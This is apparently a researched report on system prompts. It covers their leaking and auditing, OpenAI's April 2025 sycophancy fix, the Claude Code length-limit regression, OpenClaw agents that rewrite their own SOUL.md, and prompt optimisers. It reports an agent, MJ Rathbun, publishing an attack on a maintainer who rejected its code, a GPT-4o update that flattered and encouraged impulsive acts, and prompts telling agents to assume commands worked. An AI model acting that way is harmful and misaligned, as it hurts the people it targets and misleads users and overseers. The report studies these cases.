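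Patsakis and colleagues also measured how much the prompts change. Across 12 dated Sonnet prompts, Anthropic added or removed 1,319 words per release on average, counting a replaced word as both a removal and an addition. The figure for Opus was 1,424. These are large edits, since the prompts are only about 3,000 words long. Leaked Claude prompts changed by 15,049 words per step, more than ten times as much, but the hidden instructions don't necessarily change ten times as fast, because one leak may include the tool instructions while the next leaves them out. Patsakis and colleagues therefore warn against using leaks as a history of the live product. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often the hidden part changes.

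The comparison of lengths also needs some caution. The leaks are unverified, and 341 of the 407 files had no near-duplicate in another collection to check them against. The overlap in the table supports the part of each leak that Anthropic also published, but it can't confirm the thousands of extra words. The sorting program agreed with the reference labels on 35 of 48 sample paragraphs, including only four of six on tools and four of six on safety. All five pairs come from one company, which may publish a larger or smaller share of its prompts than others would. Patsakis and colleagues did not test behaviour, so the study cannot show how far Claude's answers would change without the missing text.

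### What users might want to know

Secret prompts can contain instructions that work against a product's users. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited prompts from 88 commercial products, using public collections of leaked and disclosed prompts. They labelled individual instructions as protective of users or problematic for them, across eight areas such as privacy, honesty and the safety of actions. A language model proposed the labels and trained annotators checked them. A "problematic" label stood only if three experts all agreed.

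Of the 88 products, all but one had at least one protective instruction, but 34 also had a problematic one. One prompt told the model to work a user's personal information into its replies without revealing that it was doing so. Another told an agent to assume a command had worked if it did not see the expected output.

The second instruction shows why investigators need the prompt. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that her money is on its way when the payment has failed. From the log, this would look like a mistake by the model. But if the prompt told the agent to assume success, the developer caused the error, and switching to a better model might not fix it.

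The audit is less useful as a ranking of companies. Anthropic's products averaged 62 protective instructions, the most of any company, but longer prompts can hold more instructions, and Anthropic's own Claude proposed the first set of labels. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, with 3,249 instructions in its summary and 2,420 labelled entries in its description of the data. Like Patsakis and colleagues, Lin and colleagues studied the text of the prompts and did not test what the products did.

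Most users seem to want some disclosure. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, of whom 68% definitely wanted transparency about system prompts and another 21% wanted it in some situations, such as when receiving legal or medical advice. Lin and colleagues cite this as nearly 90% of users demanding greater transparency, which is too strong because for 21% it depended on the situation. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI, since 44% used it at least daily, and it is easy to say yes to more information in a survey.

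The answers about timing and format are more useful. The full prompt was the most popular format at 27%, just ahead of a summary at 23%. About 55% wanted information about the prompt when the system was updated. A dated list of changes with short explanations might satisfy them, but a company that published its prompt once and then edited it silently would not.

### Objections to publishing

Companies have reason to keep prompts secret, because attackers could study the text to find ways around its restrictions. 73% of the people surveyed by Neumann and colleagues accepted this as a valid concern, although most of them still wanted transparency.

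Secrecy is a weak defence. Patsakis and colleagues looked for five common protections against manipulation and found at least one in prompts from 35 of the 62 companies. Most of these companies relied only on an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Since the texts came mainly from leaks, that instruction had often failed. Secrecy may work more often than this suggests, because a collection of leaks can't include the prompts that never leaked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample may also under-represent well-protected products.

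The risk also varies between lines of the prompt. If the refund shop publishes its 30-day limit, honest customers benefit and fraudsters gain little. But fraudsters can avoid the exact signs of fraud that trigger a manual review if the shop publishes those too. The shop could publish the refund rules and keep the fraud checks in separate software, where the model can't leak them.

Prompts can have commercial value too. In July 2025, OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT that ran on custom instructions it had written with teachers and other education experts. A competitor with the text could have copied much of that work in minutes. But Willison asked ChatGPT for the prompt in several ways and got the same answer each time, so OpenAI was not protecting it very well.

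Copying also happens without official publication. Patsakis and colleagues found that prompts for Anthropic's Chrome extension and Perplexity's browser assistant shared up to 40% of their five-word sequences. The researchers could not tell whether one company had borrowed from the other or both had followed a common convention. Half of the sequences in one prompt from Tencent's coding assistant also appeared in the prompt of Cline, another coding agent. Publication would make copying easier, so a company that has spent months refining its tool instructions has a fair reason to object. The objection is weaker for rules about how an agent treats customers.

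Lin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies show their prompts confidentially to independent auditors before release. Products that pass would get a public certificate. This would protect trade secrets and could catch instructions that work against users. But the certificate would apply only to the version the auditors saw, and an employee could later change the prompt, as happened at xAI. The company would therefore also have to prove which version it was using, for instance by committing to a text before the agent makes any decisions.

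### Rules on disclosure

Measure 7.1 of the European Union's code of practice for AI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign the code to describe in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate. The description must include the system prompt. This does not require the company to publish the prompt, and the quoted passage does not mention a record of later edits. The measure applies to model developers, so it would not cover the instructions an online shop writes for its refund agent.

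Some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes, according to Neumann and colleagues. A regulator with the full prompt could check it against a disputed decision, but this helps customers only if the regulator takes up their case.

Prompts can also become evidence in court. Lin and colleagues describe a case in Shanghai in which two developers went to prison for rewriting a companion app's system prompts to make it generate prohibited content. They take the ruling to mean that whoever controls the system prompt is legally responsible for it. If other courts agree, companies will have good reason to keep every version of a prompt, with its date and the name of the person who changed it, even if they never publish them.

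## When developers change the prompt

Developers edit system prompts mainly because it is the fastest way to change what a model does. The new text applies from the next request without retraining, and developers can restore the old text just as quickly. This speed also helps when a company has to limit the damage from a bad model update.

### A stopgap for flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The prompt edit gave users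 partial relief during that day, which mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* examines leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the edit. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the problem, although an employee had at first blamed the system message. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer.

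The likely cause was in the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Someone who had only the two prompts could easily have blamed the difference between them.

### Goblins in Codex

OpenAI's instruction to Codex to avoid mentioning goblins also made up for a fault in training. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. During training, a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style also tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

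The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins, OpenAI added the instruction. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

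This edit suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. OpenAI published a command that copies Codex's instructions, deletes any line that mentions goblins, and starts Codex with the rest. The same model can behave in two ways depending on one line, and nobody could explain the difference from a log that recorded only "GPT-5.5".

### Four days of shorter answers

In April 2026, Anthropic edited Claude Code's system prompt and got worse results. It was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than its predecessor. The extra text helped the model with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried several ways to shorten it. One was to tell the model, in a new line of the system prompt, to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task required more detail (Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).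 The line went live with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and found no loss of quality in the evaluations it ran. When it investigated users' complaints, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed individual lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (prompt ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the change on 20 April, four days after release.

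More weeks of the original tests would probably not have revealed the problem, because those tests didn't include the kind of task that the line made worse. An agent correcting a typo has little to write between tool calls, but one tracing a fault through ten files may need to note what it has ruled out, and those notes stay in the context for later steps. Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit did harm, but this explanation would fit its remark that longer output helps with hard problems.

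The 3% figure comes from one evaluation in the set, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or say whether it means percentage points. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls it a "3% quality drop", which overgeneralises from one result. Anthropic also says that the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, so the same words might have been harmless in a different prompt.

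Anthropic wrote the line for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers who had deliberately stayed with an older model still got the new instruction.

### Three faults that looked like one decline

The length limit can't explain complaints that began in early March. Anthropic traced these to two earlier changes, neither of which involved the text of the system prompt.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. A message inside the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

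The other fault was a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to save time and money by deleting older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from staff, who took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

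| Change | Dates | What changed | Models | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | A setting | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The conversation history | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who returned to idle sessions |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | The system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Anyone with a task that the limit made harder |

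A developer who kept the default effort and began a new session each morning would have seen poorer work from 4 March until 7 April. Another who had chosen high effort but often resumed old sessions would have had no trouble until 26 March. Both might have complained again after 16 April. Together, their complaints would look like a single decline with no clear starting date.

By Anthropic's dates, only the first two of the three changes overlapped, though InfoQ describes all three as overlapping. None was active between 10 and 16 April, but users who were slow to update may have had the bug for longer.

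Averages can also make it hard to notice faults that affect only some users. If a bug affects one session in five and cuts success in those sessions from 80% to 60%, overall success falls only to 76%. Anthropic says it initially struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. The API was unaffected, so a researcher testing the same models there would not have found them.

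Whether a case is unusual also depends on the user. Anthropic called the resumed sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spent more time in them than in new ones.

Users with detailed logs could make a stronger case than those who relied on impressions. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The symptoms she found fit the causes Anthropic described, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims.

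### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It said it had built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and had told its developers to limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. Any change that might reduce intelligence would go through broader tests, a soak period (a wait in which problems can surface) and a gradual release.

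Besides its measures on the prompt, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to improve its automated code reviews. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

The new evaluations would probably have caught the length limit. Wider staff use of the public version might have exposed the bug, but only if enough of them had returned to idle sessions. The lower effort setting was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic knew it reduced intelligence slightly but misjudged whether users would accept this. Staff and customers still sometimes use different versions. Willison reported later in 2026 that Anthropic employees get new Claude Code features first.

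Anthropic did not promise to publish Claude Code's prompt or to announce every edit. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that a company misleads users if it publishes test scores and then changes the prompt used in the tests. A Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limit. The phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not from the length-limit line, so both accounts could be true. Users could have checked quickly if Anthropic had published the prompt.

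### What an ordinary release changes

Anthropic's chat apps have a separate system prompt, which also changed when Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April. Because Anthropic publishes this one, Willison could compare it with the February version for Opus 4.6.

Some edits accompanied new features. For example, Claude now had to search for a suitable tool before saying that it couldn't do something. Other edits set policy on sensitive subjects. If a user showed signs of disordered eating, Claude was not to give specific numbers for diet or exercise anywhere in the conversation. After it refused a request for child safety reasons, it had to treat all later requests in that conversation with extreme caution. It could also decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question. Some edits changed style, including an instruction to keep answers concise.

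Anthropic also deleted a reminder that Donald Trump was president. Opus 4.6 had needed the reminder because its training data ended too early, but the new model's reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2026.

Edits like these can differ greatly in how much they change behaviour. Deleting the reminder about Trump probably changed very few answers, because the new model already knew who was president. But the rule on disordered eating could make the model refuse to give a precise calorie target it would otherwise have given.

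### Telling a prompt change from a model change

If Claude's answers seemed different on 17 April, the cause could have been the new prompt, the new model or both. In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally than earlier models, so old prompts could produce unexpected results, and it advised users to adjust them. An instruction that Opus 4.6 had followed loosely could therefore affect Opus 4.7's answers more, even if its wording stayed the same.

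Opus 4.7 also used tools less often and passed less work to helper agents, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). In the chat apps, the new prompt instructed the model to try its tools before asking the user for missing information. The first change tends to reduce tool calls and the second tends to increase them, so a researcher who counted tool calls before and after the release might see no difference and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

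Anthropic has described Opus 4.7's verbosity somewhat inconsistently. In its best-practices guide, published on release day, it described the model as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6. A week later, it described the model as quite verbose compared with its predecessor. The guide may describe the model with the length limit in place, or the two statements may refer to different kinds of task.

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the prompt stays the same. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) describes how models handled code that contained its own tests. In Rust code, Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out all the tests, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. With one type of Python test, Haiku 3 kept every test, Haiku 3.5 removed them all and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. Some software also changes the prompt whenever the model changes. The coding agent OpenCode picks one of nine base prompts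 according to the model's name (*Harness Engineering*, 2026), so anyone who switches models may unknowingly switch prompts too.

A researcher has to test each model with each prompt to separate the two effects. Suppose the refund shop upgrades its model and prompt at the same time and measures how often the agent asks the customer a question before deciding. The figures here are invented.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
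|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 10% |

The shop would see only the fall from 40% to 10%. The new prompt alone lowers the rate by 10 percentage points, and the new model alone lowers it by 5. The other 15 points appear only when both change, perhaps because the new model follows an instruction that the old one often ignored.

Anthropic covered part of this table when it investigated the length limit. It tested the line on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and found a similar drop, so it could rule out the new model as the sole cause. Outsiders can run such tests only while the provider still offers both models, and for the chat apps they have only the published part of the prompt.

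Edits between model releases are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its archive page, lists three versions of the prompt for the same model. By 30 October, Anthropic had removed the section about acting before asking but kept a shorter line with similar advice. It had also added rules about children's medicines, including one against giving a parent a dose from memory if Claude couldn't find the product's label. The revision of 9 November mostly updated product names. If Claude's answers about doses changed between September and November, the new rules would be the most likely reason, though Anthropic could also have changed something it doesn't publish.

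### Who pays for frequent edits

The rules on children's medicines are a good reason to edit prompts after release, because a small dosing error can seriously harm an infant. Old instructions can also become a burden as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Staff had found conflicting instructions within a single request, such as one to leave documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. According to Willison, long lists of prohibitions can also make the newest models' results worse. A company that never edited its prompt could therefore get worse results each time it changed models.

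But Anthropic had also found no loss of quality before it released the length limit. Its tests may be much better now, but they can't cover everything users rely on. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.2 in Codex contained a rule against committing code, which means saving changes to a project's permanent history. The prompt for GPT-5.5 dropped it, according to *Harness Engineering*. A team that counted on reviewing changes first could have found code already committed, unless training had made the rule unnecessary. Coding tests might well miss this, since a correct program gets the same score whoever commits it.

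Ashley (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* that the burden also falls on customers, who have to rebuild their prompts and memory files for one release after another. Automated systems are especially exposed. Someone who works with an agent directly can notice and correct poor work, but a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline the fault may surface only three tasks later.

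Customers can adapt more easily if they know what changed and why. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the instructions that five coding agents sent to their models across 1,886 releases. For the four open-source agents, the researchers could also trace revisions to documented reasons. Users of a closed agent have to rely on what its developer chooses to explain.

How much notice users should get depends on the reason for the edit. When GPT-4o encouraged people to act on impulse, OpenAI was right to change the prompt first and explain later. Anthropic's length limit was far less urgent, since a few more weeks of long answers would mainly have used more tokens. Anthropic could have announced the exact text in advance and let existing users keep the old prompt until they chose the new one. Only letting users switch back afterwards would have protected fewer people, because most users kept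 the lower effort setting even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it.

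## When an agent rewrites its own instructions

Some agents can edit their own instructions, so the text can change without a developer's decision. These agents keep their character and rules in a self-description file, a text file that the software loads at every session. One example is SOUL.md, which comes with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent continuously on a user's machine and connects it to apps such as WhatsApp and Discord.

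### How an edit gets into the prompt

OpenClaw assembles a new system prompt for every run, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*. On every turn, the software pastes several files from the agent's workspace into the context, including SOUL.md, the operating rules in AGENTS.md and the long-term notes in MEMORY.md. By default, it cuts any file longer than 12,000 characters. The model receives all this along with the user's message, and it has tools for changing files, including SOUL.md. If the model outputs a request to replace a line in SOUL.md, the software saves the new version and pastes it into the next prompt.

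OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* encourages the agent to edit the file, with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and asks it to tell the user about any change.

Suppose the refund agent runs on software like this. On Monday it refuses a claim made 34 days after delivery. It then adds the line "Give long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt" to its file in response to a week of angry letters about late claims, and on Tuesday it approves an identical claim. The shop's policy and the model version are the same on both days. Anyone could quickly find the cause by comparing the two versions of the file, but only if someone had kept Monday's version.

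It can also be hard to tell when an edit took effect. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, gives two accounts of how SOUL.md reaches the model. In one, the file is already in the context when the model starts. In the other, the agent opens it as its first action, following an instruction in AGENTS.md. In the first case an edit applies from the next turn, but in the second the old wording could stay in force until a new session. OpenClaw gives helper agents only AGENTS.md and a file of notes on tools, so a helper could do part of a job without the rules in SOUL.md.

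The request to report changes is a weak safeguard. The model may not follow it, and a later edit could delete it because it is in the same file. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its prompt as advisory and recommends tool permissions and approvals for firm limits. The software blocks some changes, such as edits to certain security settings for running commands, but according to Bau Lab, the agent can edit any of its workspace files. It also wakes about every 30 minutes to check email or do maintenance, so it could change its own rules while its owner is asleep.

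Many self-edits are probably harmless. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes an agent that kept most of the stock SOUL.md and added a short section about what it had learned. But nothing in this process tests an edit before it takes effect, so a line that makes the agent worse can stay in the file until the owner notices.

### Edits that have to raise a score

Automatic prompt optimisation adds such a test. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that starts with a simple prompt, a set of example tasks and a rule for scoring the results. GEPA runs the prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any feedback, such as an error message. A language model uses this record to propose a revised prompt, which GEPA runs on the same tasks. If the average score rises, GEPA scores the revision on a separate set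 of tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates. Otherwise, it discards the revision. When GEPA has used up its allotted trial runs, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the separate set.

When GEPA chooses a prompt to revise, it draws from those that have the top score on at least one task, and favours those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the prompt with the best overall score raised it by only 6.1 points, because the search tended to stop finding better prompts.

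GEPA raised the average score across all six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Agrawal and colleagues also compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on its best benchmark, but 6 points lower on a set of competition maths problems. It also needed far fewer trial runs. On one benchmark, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, while GRPO used 24,000.

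A prompt can pass GEPA's test and still do worse on new tasks. One variant of GEPA combines parts of two successful prompts. On an instruction-following benchmark, the prompt it chose had done well on the tasks used for selection, but lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9 to 28.2 on questions GEPA hadn't used.

The result also depends on how prompts are scored. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for a prompt that described the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail. The winning prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on 30 maths problems, with five runs each, fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer. A reviewer might have found that edit odd but harmless, so reading edits is a poor substitute for testing them. A badly chosen score can also do damage by accident. For example,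 if the refund shop scored prompts by how few customers complained, a prompt that approved every claim would win.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many prompt optimisers favour short prompts and lose useful detail. Its system, ACE, keeps the instructions as a list of notes, each with an identifier and counts of how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful. In three steps, the model attempts a task, draws lessons from the result and turns them into new notes. Ordinary code then merges these into the list. ACE beat the comparison methods by an average of 10.6 percentage points on agent tasks and 8.6 on finance tasks.

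Separate notes also protect against a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrote all its notes at every step. They tested it on AppWorld, where agents use simulated versions of everyday apps. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

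ACE does not rerun tasks to check whether each new note helps, so it depends heavily on good feedback. In AppWorld, where the agent can see whether its code ran, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 57.2 without access to the correct answers. But on a task that involved labelling terms in financial reports, learning from each case without the correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. A refund agent would often lack good feedback too, because if a customer gives up after a wrongful refusal, her silence can look like success.

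| Method | What an edit changes | What an edit must pass before it stays |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A whole prompt | A higher score on a few tasks |
| ACE | Separate notes in a list | The model's own reading of the result |
| SOUL.md | Any line in the file | Nothing, unless the owner adds a check |

An agent that keeps learning in use is also harder to reproduce than one with a prompt that GEPA produced before release. A shop can publish GEPA's final prompt and leave it unchanged. If ACE runs on live cases, the agent's notes depend on every case it has handled so far. Two copies of the refund agent that start with the same prompt but serve different customers would gradually develop different rules.

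### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. He was following a policy that required human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that criticised Shambaugh by name (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. The agent later published an apology.

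The operator then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's fourth post about the case, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes the operator's statement and the full SOUL.md file. The operator described the project as a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and had mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read the post before it appeared. The statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but kept it running for six days after the attack.

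The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Its "only real rule" forbids being an asshole or leaking private information, and says everything else is "fair game". Nothing in it tells the agent to attack anyone. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate tricks people typically use to get around a model's safety training.

The file also lacks a line about restraint that appears in later versions of the default OpenClaw template. One version includes an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt, and another includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. If the template had a similar line in February, either the operator or the agent removed it from MJ Rathbun's file, but we can't tell which from the final text.

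The operator could not say who wrote some of the most relevant lines. According to The Shamblog, they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added to the file or changed. Shambaugh thinks some lines read like AI writing, while others have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them. The free speech line has such a mistake ("ammendment"), so the operator may have written it and forgotten. The agent could also have picked up the wording elsewhere, perhaps on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where it had spent time.

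Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the file and the agent then edited or added others.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The operator is anonymous, and the only public activity logs are on GitHub. The agent published a copy of its SOUL.md that matched the operator's apart from some missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied both. AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) sensibly says in its title that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

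### Why the released file cannot rerun the attack

Even if SOUL.md is genuine, it is only part of the system prompt, which is one of the six terms that determine an agent's behaviour. OpenClaw adds its own text and other workspace files to that prompt. The operator switched between models from several providers, and SOUL.md doesn't record which one was running. The agent's memory, its settings and the web pages it read while researching Shambaugh matter too. The public discussion on GitHub preserves the immediate task fairly well, but reconstructing the rest would involve guesswork. The agent could also have edited SOUL.md between the attack and the file's release.

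A faithful copy of the whole setup still might not repeat the attack. If an agent like this had a 2% chance of publishing an attack after each rejection, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing no attack in 20 reruns. A researcher who saw none could not conclude that the operator had lied.

The file is more useful for a different experiment, in which researchers would give it to many new agents, reject their code, and count how many publish something hostile. They could then repeat the test with the default file, or with one line removed at a time. This would show whether a line such as "Don't stand down" makes attacks more likely, but not why this agent attacked in February or who wrote that line. A dated history of the file would at least have shown which lines it contained when the agent attacked.

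### Five layers that can change

If the owner of such an agent regrets an edit, the obvious remedy is to restore the old file. Tallam argues that this may not restore the old behaviour, because the edit can already have affected other parts of the agent. The argument treats an agent as five layers and gives each a score for how hard it is to govern:

load = speed of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (visibility + 0.05)

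Each quantity ranges from 0 to 1. Influence is how strongly a change in that layer affects the other layers and the agent's behaviour. The 0.05 prevents division by zero.

| Layer | What it contains | Illustrative load |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's basic abilities | 0.07 |
| Later training | Its trained habits and refusals | 0.08 |
| Self-description | Files such as SOUL.md | 0.02 |
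| Memory | Stored notes from earlier sessions | 0.61 |
| Changes to the weights in use | Training on the agent's own experience | 0.90 |

In Tallam's illustrative scores, the self-description layer has the lowest load even though it changes fastest, because Tallam sets its visibility at 1.00 and its reversibility at 0.95. These values suit a file whose owner reads every edit and keeps every version. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't say when two lines in the agent's file were added, so visibility there was much lower. The 0.95 also describes how easily someone can restore the text, but users care whether the behaviour returns too.

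Tallam calls the problem a ratchet. Suppose the refund agent adds its line about long-standing customers and follows it for a month, saving notes such as "approved at 41 days, loyal customer". The shop then notices the edit and restores the original file, but the notes remain and can still make the agent more likely to approve late claims. The agent will save more of these notes the longer the shop takes to notice the edit.

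### The rollback experiment

Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. There were four conditions:

- the original description with no memory (the control)
- the edited description with no memory
- the edited description with memory from a series of conversations
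- the original description again, with that memory kept

In each condition the agent answered five difficult questions about work, such as whether to pay a suspicious invoice or install a security patch that might break a customer's system. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored from 1 to 7 how closely each answer matched the edited style. The control averaged 2.0. The edited description averaged 7.0 both with and without memory. After the original description returned, the average fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that remained was therefore:

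(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

After the rollback, the answers also no longer matched the agent's visible instructions. Someone who read only the restored file would have expected a cautious agent. The judge's score for how well the answers fitted the active self-description was 3.6 after the rollback, compared with 7.0 in the other three conditions.

The figure of 0.68 is imprecise. The experiment used one model family, and a model from the same family did the scoring. If each of the five questions received one score, a one-point difference on one answer would change the ratio by 0.04. The choice of measure matters more, since 65% of the shift remained when the judge scored how far each answer favoured immediate action, and 94% remained when it scored thoroughness. The scale also stopped at 7, so the scores could not show whether memory had strengthened the edited style.

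The memories themselves are a bigger problem for the interpretation. In the conversations that produced them, the user said that the team hated long analysis, wanted few caveats and valued speed over completeness. An agent that stored these preferences had good reason to keep its answers short after the rollback, regardless of what had been in its self-description in the meantime. The experiment had no condition in which an agent built up the same memories under the original description, so the edit may have contributed nothing to the 5.4.

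### What the second run measured

Tallam later ran a larger test with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks with three runs each. No model acted as judge. Software compared each answer with the control answer to the same task, using one measure that counted character changes and another that estimated the difference in meaning. On the meaning measure, the average share of the shift that remained after the rollback was 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures appear to strongly support the first result.

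The distances behind these ratios are less convincing. A distance of 0 means that the software found no difference in meaning from the control.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited description, no memory | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

The restored agents were about as far from the control as agents with the edited description and no memory. But two answers can be equally far from the control in different directions, so this doesn't mean the restored agents kept the edited style. Tallam acknowledges that the run can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the general effect of adding text to the context.

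The design suggests that the second explanation is right. The memory in this run was a fixed set of 50 short questions and answers about software, unrelated to the tasks and not written by the agents. After the rollback, nothing in the agents' input depended on the edited description, and the model keeps nothing between calls, so the edit couldn't have persisted. The memory could still change the answers, though. GPT-4o-mini's control answers averaged 1,580 characters, while its answers after the rollback averaged 575, perhaps because the model imitated the short answers in memory.

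The ratios also count every difference from the control as drift, although a second run of the control might have differed from the first by chance. Tallam expects these chance differences to be close to zero, but the run didn't measure them. If they had averaged 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini, subtracting that from both distances would cut the remaining share from about 0.76 to 0.51.

Tallam plans a study of 2,700 answers with two further conditions. The first restores the description and clears the memory. Its result is almost certain in advance, because the model gets exactly the same input as in the control. The second replaces the memory with filler text of the same length, which should show whether any added text has a similar effect.

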